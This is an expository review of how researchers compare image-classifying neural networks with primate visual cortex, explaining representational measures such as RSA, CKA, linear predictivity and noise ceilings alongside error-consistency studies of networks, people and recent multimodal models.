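# Comparing neural networks with primate visual cortex by their decisions and by their representations

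## The question and the systems compared

Neuroscientists and computer scientists compare artificial neural networks with the visual system of primates, such as monkeys, apes and humans. Some hope to learn how the brain recognises objects, since a network that worked like the brain would give them a model they could examine part by part. Others want to understand the network itself. They can compare the two by their representations, the patterns of activity that a picture evokes in neurons or in a model's units, or by their decisions, meaning which pictures each gets right and wrong. A network can closely resemble the brain on one kind of comparison but differ greatly on the other.

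In this literature, an observer is anything that responds to pictures, whether it is a person, a monkey, a recorded area of the brain or a model. Suppose two observers, a person and an image classifier, each name the object in 100 pictures and get 90 right. Supervising the classifier mostly means deciding which of its answers to check. The supervisor already knows that people miss objects that are small, dark or half hidden. If the classifier works the way a person does, the supervisor can check only the pictures with such objects. If it works some other way, its ten mistakes could be in any of the pictures.

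### From image to choice

In a primate, the retina turns light into electrical signals, which pass through the thalamus to the visual cortex at the back of the brain. They then travel through areas V1, V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex, or IT. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, estimate the delay at each step at roughly 10 milliseconds, so that activity specific to the picture fills much of IT about 100 milliseconds after the light arrives. Monkeys can report what they saw in as little as 250 milliseconds and people in about 350. IT sends its output to the perirhinal cortex, the medial temporal lobe, the frontal cortex and several regions below the cortex, as Eldridge and Sugase-Miyamoto (2025) describe in *Neural correlates of visual learning and object representation in inferior temporal lobe*, so its activity comes before the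 choice and the hand movement that reports it.

Geometry helps explain why the brain needs so many stages. If each neuron in an area has its own axis, showing how strongly it fires, then the area's response to a picture is a single point in a space with very many dimensions. When a car in the picture shifts or turns, the point moves, and all the possible views of that car form a surface. In the retina these surfaces are sharply curved, and the car's surface is tangled with those for chairs and faces. By IT the surfaces are flatter and lie apart. DiCarlo and colleagues call this process untangling, and they stress that no stage adds information about the object; the later stages only put what the retina sent into a form that is easier to use.

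"Easier to use" has an exact meaning here. A linear readout multiplies each neuron's firing rate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold:

s = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ, and the answer is "car" if s is greater than c.

If three neurons fire at 20, 5 and 10 spikes per second and have weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.2, the weighted sum s is 10 − 5 + 2 = 7. This is above a threshold of 4, so the answer is "car". The choice depends only on s, which is called the decision variable. Geometrically, the readout is a flat boundary through the space of firing rates, with cars on one side and everything else on the other. A flat boundary works well on IT, where a few hundred neurons are enough for high accuracy. It works badly on the retina, where the surfaces for different objects wind through each other and no flat boundary can separate them. Neuroscientists like this rule partly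 because a single neuron further along could carry it out, with its synapses as the weights.

There is also evidence that primates rely on IT. Stimulating neurons there shifts monkeys' reports of complex objects in a predictable direction, and damage to IT can make it hard for an animal to tell such objects apart. But DiCarlo and colleagues acknowledge that the damage sometimes has little effect, and that some studies found no deficit. They suspect that the outcome depends on the task and on which other visual strategies the animal can use to do it. If they are right, even two monkeys could reach the same answer using different strategies.

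An image classifier also works in stages. The first layer receives the pixel values, and each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of values from the layer before and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. Training adjusts the weights on labelled pictures, very often from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs commonly used with 1,000 categories. The last layer produces one score per category, and the category with the highest score is the model's answer. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, take the penultimate layer as the model's representation of the picture. That layer holds from about a thousand to about ten million values, depending on the model. The last layer is usually a linear readout of it, with trained weights.

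The idea that a network's layers resemble brain areas gained ground because of a result in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014), although nothing in this design guarantees the resemblance. They looked for a network that matched people's performance at categorizing objects and did not constrain it to match any neural data, yet it predicted the responses of neurons in V4 and IT very well.

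### Activity, decoded decisions and actual choices

A researcher can compare the two systems at three points. The earliest is their internal activity. The researcher shows the same pictures to a monkey and a network, records the monkey's firing rates and the network's unit values, and measures how similar the patterns are. This comparison doesn't use either system's choices, so a difference in activity counts whether or not it would change an answer.

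A researcher can also decode decisions from the activity by fitting a readout on some of the pictures, with their correct labels, and applying it to others. Qian and colleagues did this for both monkeys and networks. For a pair of categories such as boats and chairs, they reduced each representation to 25 dimensions, found the axis along which the two categories were furthest apart relative to their spread, and took each picture's position on that axis as the decision variable. Their decision-variable correlation measures whether the pictures that look most boat-like to one observer also look most boat-like to the other. They describe it as a measure of representational similarity because they infer the decisions from the activity.

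Finally, researchers can compare the choices that observers actually make. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compared people's and networks' answers to the same pictures and measured their error consistency. This is how much they agree on which pictures they get right, beyond the agreement their accuracies alone would produce. The people chose among 16 everyday categories. The networks had 1,000 finer ones, so the researchers averaged a network's probabilities for all the breeds of dog to get its probability for "dog". A network's choice can therefore depend partly on the researchers' rule for combining categories.

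A decoded decision is what a linear rule could extract from the recorded neural activity, and it may differ from the animal's actual decision. The animal's brain might weight those neurons quite differently, or base the choice on neurons that the electrodes missed. Using the animal's actual choices avoids this problem, but they don't directly show the neural activity that produced them.

### Why accuracy cannot settle it

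The two observers with 90 correct answers each might make their ten errors on the same ten pictures, or they might have no error in common, in which case one is right and the other wrong on 20 pictures out of 100. If their errors were independent, they would share about one (a tenth of a tenth of 100). Each observer scores 90 in every case, but an overseer who knew where the person fails could locate all of the classifier's errors in the first case and none in the second.

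Two systems that give identical answers may still use different methods. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish a decision rule (the mapping from inputs to outputs) from a strategy (the procedure that carries it out). They use two sorting algorithms as an example. Quicksort splits a list around one of its items and sorts the two parts, while Mergesort sorts two halves and merges them. Both return the same sorted list, so nobody could tell from the output which one was used. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that consistent errors are necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

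The "necessary" half holds only when errors come from something about the pictures. Two people who recognised objects in exactly the same way, and whose only mistakes were occasional slips of the finger, would make errors on unrelated pictures. This matters less for hard pictures, where most errors presumably come from what is in the picture.

### The macaque recordings

Much of the evidence about monkeys in this debate comes from one set of recordings, reported by Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015) in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*. They started from 64 three-dimensional computer models of objects, eight in each of eight categories: animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. They rendered each object in greyscale and pasted it onto a randomly chosen natural scene, so on average the background gave no clue to the object. In 640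 of the pictures, the object appeared in a fixed view at a fixed size. Its position, size and angle varied moderately in a second set of 2,560 pictures and widely in a third set of 2,560.

That makes 5,760 pictures, or 720 per category. Qian and colleagues reused the recordings but worked with 3,200 pictures, or 400 per category. That number is consistent with the fixed-view set (80 per category) plus one of the two larger sets (320 per category).

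Two adult male rhesus macaques kept their eyes on a dot while pictures appeared for 100 milliseconds each, separated by 100 milliseconds of blank grey. They had no other task. Each animal had one grid of electrodes in V4 and two in IT. From 576 electrodes across both animals, the researchers kept the 296 that responded best to pictures, 128 in V4 and 168 in IT. Most of these sites picked up several neighbouring neurons at once, so calling them "neurons" is imprecise. The main analysis used each site's average firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after each picture appeared.

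The neural response to each picture is an average over many viewings, typically about 50 and never fewer than 28. Averaging removes much of the noise that a brain has to cope with at a single glance. Majaj and colleagues estimated that a readout working from single viewings would need about 60 times as many sites to do equally well. Because of this averaging, researchers who use such data to compare two observers "trial by trial" match them on the same picture, not on the same showing of it.

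The choices in the study came from 104 people, not from the monkeys. The participants, tested online, saw a picture for 100 milliseconds and then clicked on one of eight options. The researchers used their answers to compute a sensitivity score for each of 64 tests, such as telling cars from other objects in moderately varied views. The score, d′, equals Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate), where Z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. An observer with no bias towards either answer who is right 84 per cent of the time has a d′ of 2. Majaj and colleagues then asked which readouts of the monkeys' neurons would score high and low on the same tests as the people did.

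With about 100 sites or more, readouts of IT produced a pattern of scores across the 64 tests that was statistically indistinguishable from an individual person's. Individual people's scores typically correlated at 0.93 with those of the whole group. No readout of V4 came close to matching the human pattern. V4 readouts beat people on some tests with fixed views but fell well behind on tests with varied views. By extrapolation, about 22,000 V4 sites would match people's typical level of performance, but their pattern of scores would still differ from people's, while about 530 IT sites would match both the level and the pattern. Judged by overall performance alone, either area could therefore seem to be the basis of human recognition.

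This is strong evidence about IT, but it is coarse. It concerns 64 tests, each averaged over many pictures, and two observers can find the same tests hard while failing on different pictures within them. Majaj and colleagues also had to assume that monkeys and people have equivalent patterns of performance. Anyone who reuses the recordings can only infer a monkey's "decision" about one of these pictures by decoding it from the neural activity. The recordings came from two monkeys, and a table or a plane may not matter to a monkey in the way it does to a person. Qian and colleagues advise caution in extending their own results to humans for that reason.

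### What the overseer assumes

The overseer hopes that the classifier bases its answers on the evidence a person would use, and so fails where a person would. This hope involves three claims, and a model could satisfy one without the others.

The easiest claim to test is that the model errs on the same inputs as a person. Researchers need only the choices that each makes on the same pictures. They record which pictures each gets wrong and correct for the overlap in errors expected from their accuracies alone.

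Another claim is that the model uses the same evidence as people do. A classifier that had learned to recognise boats by the water around them would do well on ordinary photographs, since most boats are on water. It might also fail on the same photographs as people do, because thick fog hides the water along with the hull. Its errors would then look human even though its method was different. To detect the difference, an experimenter has to separate the two kinds of evidence, for instance by putting boats on random backgrounds, as Majaj and colleagues did.

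The remaining claim is that the model will go on doing both on new inputs. The boat classifier passes every test on photographs of harbours and then fails on a boat on a trailer. Geirhos and colleagues report a similar failure in real networks. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, people and networks both scored about 96 per cent. On black silhouettes of objects, people averaged 75 per cent and the networks 54. These were standard networks from 2020 or earlier, trained on ImageNet, so the size of the gap may be different in later models. But an overseer who had watched the networks only on photographs would have had no warning of the gap, and an overseer of a newer model is in the same position with any kind of picture that nobody has tried.

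## How representations are compared

A comparison of representations needs no task, so it works with macaques that make no choices, like those of Majaj and colleagues, or with a network that was never trained to name objects. It also uses the whole recorded response to each picture, which is 168 firing rates from the 168 sites in IT rather than one choice among eight categories. Researchers can also score every layer of a network against every recorded area to find out whether the early layers resemble V1 and the later ones IT, which a list of right and wrong answers would not show.

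A network's units don't correspond one-to-one with neurons, which makes the two hard to compare directly. A layer may have thousands of units while the electrodes record from a few hundred sites, and even two brains don't match neuron for neuron. Some measures avoid this problem by comparing how pictures relate to one another within each system. Others fit weights to predict each neuron's response from the responses of the units.

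### Distances between pictures

Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in 2008. It starts with the responses of two systems to the same pictures. Suppose a researcher shows a monkey and a network two pictures of boats and two of chairs, and records the activity of three neurons in the monkey and three units in the network.

| Picture | Monkey's neurons (spikes per second) | Network's units |
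|---|---|---|
| Boat 1 | 20, 10, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Boat 2 | 10, 20, 0 | 1, 2, 0 |
| Chair 1 | 0, 10, 20 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Chair 2 | 10, 0, 20 | 0, 1, 2 |

The researcher never compares a neuron with a unit. Instead, the next step is to measure how far apart the pictures are within each observer. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, define the distance between two pictures as 1 minus the correlation between their patterns. For the monkey's two boats, each pattern has a mean of 10, so the deviations from the mean are (10, 0, −10) and (0, 10, −10). Their products add up to 100, and each set of squared deviations adds up to 200. The correlation is 100/200 = 0.5, and so is the distance. Four pictures make six pairs:

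| Pair | Distance in the monkey | Distance in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Boat 1, Boat 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Boat 1, Chair 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Boat 1, Chair 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Boat 2, Chair 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Boat 2, Chair 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Chair 1, Chair 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The RSA score is the correlation between the two columns of distances, which is 0.70 here. In both observers, the boats are close together and so are the chairs. The main difference is that Boat 2 and Chair 1 are far apart in the monkey, but in the network they are as close as the two boats are.

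This score stays the same if the researcher lists the neurons in another order, doubles every response to one picture, or adds 5 spikes per second to all three neurons' responses to it. With this kind of distance, RSA therefore depends only on the pattern of responses across neurons, not on how strongly a picture drives the whole population.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses similarities where RSA uses distances. In its common linear form, the researcher first subtracts each neuron's average over all the pictures. The similarity of two pictures is then the sum, over neurons, of the products of their responses. For four pictures this makes a table K of 4 × 4 numbers for the monkey (including each picture's similarity to itself) and a matching table L for the network. The score runs from 0 to 1:

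CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

With the monkey's rates counted in tens of spikes, the three sums are 30, 40 and 27.25, so CKA is 30/√1,090, or 0.91. CKA stays the same if a whole representation is multiplied by a constant, or if one neuron's rate rises equally for every picture. It changes if one neuron's responses become ten times larger, because that neuron then dominates the sums. The same activity scored 0.70 on the other measure, so neither number can be read as a percentage of resemblance.

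### What a rotation hides

Rotating the space of firing rates also leaves CKA unchanged. A rotation replaces the neurons with mixtures of them that preserve the distance between every pair of responses. Suppose one neuron's rate, a, is 10 for a face and 0 for food, and another's, b, is 0 for the face and 10 for the food. Replacing them with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 changes the response to the face to about (7, 7) and the response to the food to about (7, −7). The two responses are as far apart as before, but neither unit now responds only to faces. RSA is also unchanged by rotation when it uses straight-line distances, and roughly unchanged when it uses correlations.

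Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, argue that mixing neurons' responses together matters to the brain, because a neuron further along connects to only a small subset of the neurons before it and may be unable to undo the mixing. Their alternative to RSA breaks the responses down into 20 components, none with negative values, and repeats this 50 times. It then counts how often each pair of pictures has the same strongest component, and correlates those counts between brain and network. In simulations, rotating a representation lowered this score, while RSA still rated the two versions as highly similar.

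Marvi and colleagues applied their measure to brain scans of four people. Networks trained on photographs matched the ventral stream, the pathway for recognising objects, better than the dorsal stream, which guides action, or the lateral stream, which handles motion and social scenes. The networks had appeared highly aligned with all three streams under both RSA and linear prediction. A researcher using only these older measures might have concluded that one kind of network explains most of the visual system.

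### Predicting neurons from units

Linear predictivity, the measure that Yamins and colleagues used, relies on a weighted sum like the one in a linear readout, but the sum predicts a neuron's response instead of a category:

predicted response = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the values of the network's units for a picture, and each recorded neuron gets its own weights. The researcher fits the weights on some of the pictures and tests them on others. The separate test is essential because a model with enough weights can reproduce the responses it was fitted to, whether or not the network resembles a brain. Höfling and colleagues had more than enough weights to do this, with 5,919 values per video clip and 1,000 clips to fit. They also used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights.

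The score on the test pictures can be a correlation or R², the share of the variance the predictions account for. If a neuron fires at 12, 8 and 4 for three new pictures and the predictions are 10, 8 and 6, the squared errors add up to 8. The squared deviations of the neuron's responses from their mean of 8 add up to 32, so R² is 1 − 8/32 = 0.75.

Linear prediction tolerates more changes to a representation than RSA or CKA does. Without the ridge penalty, any linear mixing of the units that loses no information leaves the predictions unchanged, even if it stretches some units and shrinks others. Marvi and colleagues defend this tolerance on the usual grounds that later brain areas probably apply roughly linear functions to their input.

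Units that don't match the recorded neurons barely lower a network's score, however. If one group of units responds to boats and another to water, while the neurons respond only to boats, the fit gives the water units weights near zero and the score stays high. But the network's last layer may rely heavily on the water units to classify an image as a boat. Linear predictivity shows that the information in the neurons is also in the network, but not whether the network uses it.

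### How high a score could go

A neuron's response to the same picture varies from one viewing to the next, and no model that sees only the picture can predict that variation. The highest correlation any model could reach is the noise ceiling. If the pictures cause variance S in the neuron's response, each viewing adds noise with variance N, and the researcher averages n viewings, then over a long recording

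ceiling = √(S / (S + N/n))

With S = 1 and N = 4, the ceiling is 0.45 for one viewing, 0.71 for four and 0.96 for 50. A correlation of 0.45 would therefore be the highest possible for single viewings, but poor for averages like those in the macaque recordings. So researchers often divide a model's score by the ceiling before comparing it with scores from other data.

Researchers can't observe S directly, so they estimate the ceiling from repeated viewings. A common method is to split the viewings into two halves, average each half and calculate the correlation r between the averages. The estimated ceiling is then √(2r/(1 + r)). In the example with four viewings, r would be 1/3 and the formula would give the correct value, 0.71. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, warn that people often omit the square root, which is right for R²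 but wrong for a correlation. In this example, omitting it would give a ceiling of 0.5, and a model with a correlation of 0.6 would wrongly appear to exceed the ceiling.

Their main finding is that the usual estimators can fail when different people are treated as the repeats, as they often are in studies of films and stories. The estimators work well if every viewing evokes the same underlying response, but people's brains differ. An extreme case would be two people and no noise. At the same spot in the cortex, one person's activity follows the faces in a film, the other's follows the speech, and the two are uncorrelated. A model that tracked both faces and speech could predict the average of their activity perfectly, so the true ceiling is 1. The split-half method puts the ceiling at 0 because it finds no correlation between the two people.

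Maier and colleagues derived formulas for this error and checked them on simulated recordings, where they knew the true ceiling. When responses differed between repeats, the split-half method and a related variance-based method underestimated the ceiling by an amount that shrank in proportion to 1/n. Some researchers have used another popular estimate as an upper bound, which correlates each person's responses with the average across everyone, including that person. In simulations resembling scans of 16 people watching an episode of *Sherlock*, this estimate fell below the true ceiling once there were about eight people. The estimators behaved similarly on the real scans, but the size of the error cannot be determined from them because many different true ceilings would produce the same curves.

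The estimated ceiling can also be too high. If the repeats share noise, such as a slow drift in the scanner, the estimators count it as signal. The variance-based and split-half estimates also tend to be too high in short recordings with a weak signal, because the formula replaces negative values with zero but keeps values inflated by chance.

A claim that a model has "reached the noise ceiling" is therefore hard to assess without knowing how the researchers estimated the ceiling. Maier and colleagues suspect that low estimates help explain why published models so often exceed their ceilings. They recommend reporting a range when only a lower bound on the ceiling is available. A raw correlation of 0.4 with a lower bound of 0.5 would become "between 0.4 and 0.8". Their analysis leaves out RSA, and they tested it on scans and scalp recordings, so it provides little evidence about how large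 the problem is for electrode recordings from monkey cortex.

### When a model matches a brain as well as another brain does

A model's score can also be compared with the score another brain gets in its place. Feather and colleagues proposed this comparison in 2025 as the NeuroAI Turing Test, which a model passes if it resembles a brain as closely as brains resemble one another. Höfling and colleagues applied the test to 47 image and video models. They used data from ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second clips in an fMRI scanner, which measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels. The researchers divided the visual cortex into 19 regions, chose each model's best layer for each region on one set of clips, and scored that layer on 102 others.

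Many models passed under linear prediction. According to the study's table of scores, the best model equalled or beat the average score between two people in 13 of the 19 regions. It fell short in V2, V4, V7 and three areas sensitive to motion, though in V2 it reached 0.97 of the human-to-human score. The highest-scoring models included three versions of V-JEPA 2, which learns from unlabelled video. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with text, and VGGT, which learns to reconstruct scenes in three dimensions, were also near the top, even though these models differ in design, training data and goal. Höfling and colleagues cite a similar result from Conwell and colleagues (2024), who found that very different architectures can align with the brain about equally well.

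A model can pass this test while explaining little of the variance in brain activity. One V-JEPA 2 model scored 1.10 times the human-to-human figure in V1 but explained only about 17 per cent of the variance there. The network has an advantage because its activations contain no scanner noise, whereas one person's scan is a noisy predictor of another's. When Höfling and colleagues removed much of that noise by predicting each person from the average of the other nine, the score to beat was substantially higher. They also point out that models can resemble a brain slightly in many more ways than they can resemble it closely, so equally low scores are weak evidence that two models are alike.

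RSA gave different results on the same scans. The V-JEPA 2 model with the highest overall scores reached 0.57 of the human-to-human score in V1 and 0.86 in V6, an area in the dorsal stream. The choice of measure can also change how the models rank. Under RSA, a network trained to find texture edges in indoor scenes and one version of CLIP both reached 0.34 of the human-to-human score in V1. Under linear prediction, the edge network explained 8 per cent of the variance there and CLIP explained 15 per cent. Soni et al. (2024) and Ahlert et al. (2024) had already reported that model rankings are inconsistent across measures.

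To separate the tied models, Höfling and colleagues added a test that uses all the regions together. They score one person's V1 against each of the 19 regions in another person, which gives a list of 19 scores. They make the same list for the model layer that best matches V1, then correlate the two lists. With only three regions, for example, one person's V1 might score 1.0 with another person's V1, 0.5 with V4 and 0.3 with a later region. One network's layer might score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and another's 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. The networks tie on V1, but the first network's list correlates with the person's at almost 1 and the second's at −0.72, because the second network's layer resembles the later region more than it resembles V1.

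No model matched the agreement between people on this test. The V-JEPA 2 models did badly in most regions despite their high scores, and the number of models still in contention dropped sharply for most regions. This is good evidence that the tied models were not equivalent, but weaker evidence about what the right pattern is, because the people's lists agreed less well in some regions (0.68 in V4, against 0.91 in V1) and matched the brain's physical wiring better than chance in only six. Höfling and colleagues would still accept a model with a high predictive score as a tool for forecasting neural responses, but they want more evidence before anyone calls it a model of how the brain computes.

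### Mapping in both directions

Requiring models to match brains unit by unit would limit the flexibility of fitted weights, but Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, think this can be too strict. If predicting one mouse's responses from another's requires some mixing of neurons, a comparison that forbids mixing would wrongly reject one mouse as a model of the other. They propose finding the strictest set of mappings that still predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible, and using the same set to compare models with brains.

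Thobani and colleagues tested several kinds of mapping on recordings from six brain areas in 31 mice shown 118 visual stimuli. Matching individual neurons gave the worst predictions of other mice's responses. Linear regression did much better, and a version that allowed for the nonlinear step between a neuron's input and its firing rate did better still. Matching neurons was also worse at telling brain areas apart, because it missed much of the similarity between the same area in different mice. In human scans, ordinary ridge regression was best at both prediction and telling areas apart. They conclude that a mapping can predict accurately and still distinguish brain areas well.

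They would also test prediction in the reverse direction. Two brains can each predict the other, so a model should predict the brain and the brain should predict the model. This test would expose the spare water units from the earlier example, because neurons that respond only to boats can't predict them. In the human scans, networks whose units form spatial maps, as neurons in the cortex do, predicted the brain about as well as networks without such maps. Predicting the models from the brain separated the networks strongly, and moderately map-like ones scored best. A poor score in this direction is harder to interpret when the recording covers few neurons, because the neurons that match a "spare" unit may not have been recorded. Thobani and colleagues list this as a problem still to address.

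### Agreement about a single picture

All these scores describe a whole set of pictures, but an overseer has to decide about one picture at a time. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, offer a score for each picture. They use one set of pictures to find the rotations that bring many networks' representations as close as possible to a shared average, then apply those rotations to new pictures. A picture's score is the average similarity between the networks' representations of it, taken over all pairs of networks. For example, three networks with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 would give a score of 0.7. Unlike an RSA score, this score doesn't depend on which other pictures are in the test.

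The alignment worked well for 21 networks trained on labelled images. In a test with 5,000 new pictures, a picture's pattern in one network was closest to the same picture's pattern in another 64 to 87 per cent of the time, depending on the network, compared with 0.02 per cent by chance. Pictures that scored high for one group of networks also tended to score high for very different groups. High-scoring pictures were typical examples of their category, while low-scoring ones were often cluttered or ambiguous.

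The score also rose with the number of networks that gave a picture the same label. This links representations to decisions for individual pictures, which scores for whole sets of pictures can't do. But the link is only between networks. When Saha and colleagues compared the scores with people's data on how memorable, nameable and recognisable the pictures were, they found no significant differences. They also counted matching labels whether or not the labels were correct, so a high score may mark a picture that all the networks get wrong in the same way.

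## Error consistency: agreement on which images are hard

In error consistency, two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Their wrong answers needn't match, so they still agree if one calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a truck.

Suppose a person and a classifier each name the objects in 100 pictures:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 62 | 18 |
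| Person wrong | 8 | 12 |

The person's accuracy is 0.80 and the classifier's is 0.70. They agree on 62 + 12 = 74 pictures, so the observed agreement is 0.74. Some of this agreement comes from accuracy alone. If the two accuracies are p₁ and p₂, then

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62

The first term is the chance that both are right and the second is the chance that both are wrong. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), compares the two kinds of agreement:

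κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.32

The denominator is the largest possible gain over chance, and this pair achieved about a third of it. κ is 1 if the observers agree on every picture and 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts. It is negative if each tends to succeed where the other fails.

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, derive an equivalent formula, κ = 2C / (1 − expected), where C is the covariance between the two observers' records of right and wrong answers. C equals the share of pictures that both got right minus the product of their accuracies. In the example, this is 0.62 − 0.56 = 0.06, so κ is again 0.32. They therefore interpret κ as a measure of whether two observers find the same pictures hard.

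An overseer who checked only the 20 pictures the person got wrong would find 12 of the classifier's 30 errors, compared with about six in 20 pictures chosen at random. In this example, a κ of 0.32 corresponds to finding about twice as many errors as random checking would, but the overseer would still miss 18.

### Sixteen networks and ten people

Jacob Cohen proposed κ in 1960, and social scientists and doctors use it to measure how much two people agree when they classify the same cases. Geirhos and colleagues adapted it in 2020 to compare networks with people. They were following David Green, who argued in his 1964 work on hearing that a theory of perception should predict the response to each stimulus, not just average accuracy.

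They tested 16 networks trained on ImageNet on ordinary photographs and three kinds of altered picture: black silhouettes, edge pictures that looked like line drawings, and cue-conflict pictures, which combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The correct answer for a cat with an elephant's skin was "cat". Ten people saw each altered picture for 200 milliseconds, but only two people provided the data for the ordinary photographs.

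| Pictures | People's accuracy | Networks' accuracy | κ with people in networks that do better on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict | 78% | 18% | No higher |
| Edge | 87% | 23% | No higher |
| Silhouette | 75% | 45% | Higher |
| Ordinary | about 96% | about 96% | Lower |

The accuracies for altered pictures are averages of the individual scores that Geirhos and colleagues list. In their text, they give the networks' average on silhouettes as 54 per cent, but the 16 listed scores average 45 per cent.

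On cue-conflict and edge pictures, κ between networks and people was close to zero. On cue-conflict pictures, κ averaged 0.331 between pairs of people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, scored 0.080, and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain, scored 0.066. Part of the gap between the networks' scores and the score for pairs of people was unavoidable, because two observers with accuracies of 78 and 18 per cent cannot have a κ above about 0.12.

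The networks agreed with one another more than people did on all three kinds of altered picture. The highest κ, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, even though they have different numbers of layers (121 and 18) and connect them differently. Since the networks tend to fail on the same pictures, using a second one to check the first would help less than their different designs suggest.

Networks' reliance on texture probably explains some of their low agreement with people. A network that relies on texture will call a cat with an elephant's skin an elephant, while most people will call it a cat. Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks trained on pictures with altered textures. As the share of a network's choices that followed shape rose from 21 to 81 per cent, its κ with people rose from 0.068 to 0.195. Some of the rise in κ may reflect higher accuracy, since shape was the correct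 answer.

On silhouettes, networks that did better on ImageNet also made more human-like errors. The trend was the opposite on ordinary photographs, but this is weak evidence because it depends on two people who made few errors.

### Does more training data help?

A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues compared 52 models with people on 17 sets of altered pictures (*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, 2021). They used 85,120 answers from 90 people, who worked in a darkened room. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patterned mask to limit feedback processing in the brain, because most of the networks pass signals in one direction only. Several people saw the same pictures, which κ requires. An earlier study had used 12 of the 17 kinds of alteration but shown different pictures to different people, so the researchers had to collect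 those answers again.

They calculated κ separately for each person and each level of distortion, then averaged the results. These are some of the models:

| Model | Training pictures | Accuracy | Average κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 71% | 0.281 |
| BiT (ResNet-101) | 14 million | 67% | 0.252 |
| SWSL (ResNeXt-101) | 940 million | 70% | 0.237 |
| ViT-L | 1 million | 71% | 0.222 |
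| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 56% | 0.208 |
| ViT-L, more data | 14 million | 73% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.169 |
| AlexNet | 1 million | 43% | 0.165 |

BiT and SWSL are networks of conventional design trained on larger collections of images, while ViT-L is a vision transformer, a newer design. Across all 52 models, those trained on more than ImageNet had a significantly higher κ with people, but the table contains clear exceptions. Training ViT-L on 14 times as many images made it more accurate but slightly lowered its κ. Noisy Student was the most accurate model, and much more accurate than the people, but its errors resembled theirs about as little as AlexNet's did.

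The benefit also depended on the kind of picture. On sketches, silhouettes, edge pictures, cue-conflict pictures and blurred pictures, people were more accurate than the models, and a model's accuracy predicted its κ almost perfectly. On sketches, some models trained on very large collections agreed more with people than with standard networks. On the other 12 sets, which included rotated pictures, false colours, low contrast and several kinds of noise, the best models were more accurate than people, but more accurate models didn't make more human-like errors. So there is good evidence that more data makes models err more like people on the first five kinds of picture, but little evidence of this on the rest.

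Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out why CLIP ranked highest. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images relabelled with CLIP's predictions, which brought no real improvement. A version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 also did poorly on altered images, so training on captions was not enough by itself. The amount of data could not be the whole explanation either, because Noisy Student had a low κ despite its large training set, although it had learned partly from labels predicted by another network.

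They also suggested that such different networks make the same errors because networks trained on the same pictures may learn the same shortcuts, such as recognizing boats by the water around them. If so, changing the training pictures should reduce agreement more than changing the network's design. On edge pictures, ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.68 with VGG-16, a network of different design trained on the same photographs, but only 0.10 with another ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in the styles of artworks. The same pattern held for sketches and cue-conflict pictures. On silhouettes, however, the two values were 0.71 and 0.67, so training pictures cannot account for all the agreement.

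### Models of 2025 and 2026

*LAION-C* (2025) uses unfamiliar pictures to test models trained on huge web datasets. The κ between these models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, and the researchers judged the behavioural differences "still quite large". These values are higher than those from 2021, but the pictures are different, so the increase doesn't by itself show progress.

Athreya and Malladi make a more direct comparison by reusing 80 of the 160 silhouettes from 2020 and the original ten people's answers. They tested 45 models, including 23 commercial ones such as GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini, which saw each silhouette and chose one of the 16 categories in writing. The people had averaged 72 per cent correct on these silhouettes, and 34 of the models did better. The κ between two people averaged 0.489 and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812 across pairs.

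Only four models reached that average of 0.489. Claude Opus 4.6 had a κ of 0.589 with the ten people, GPT-5.4 had 0.536, GPT-5.5 had 0.510 and GPT-5.4-Pro had 0.493. GPT-5.4-Pro's score excludes six of the 80 pictures because it gave no usable answer for them. Athreya and Malladi describe the best result as parity with people, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 includes 0.489 and one of the ten people had a higher κ, 0.616, with the other nine.

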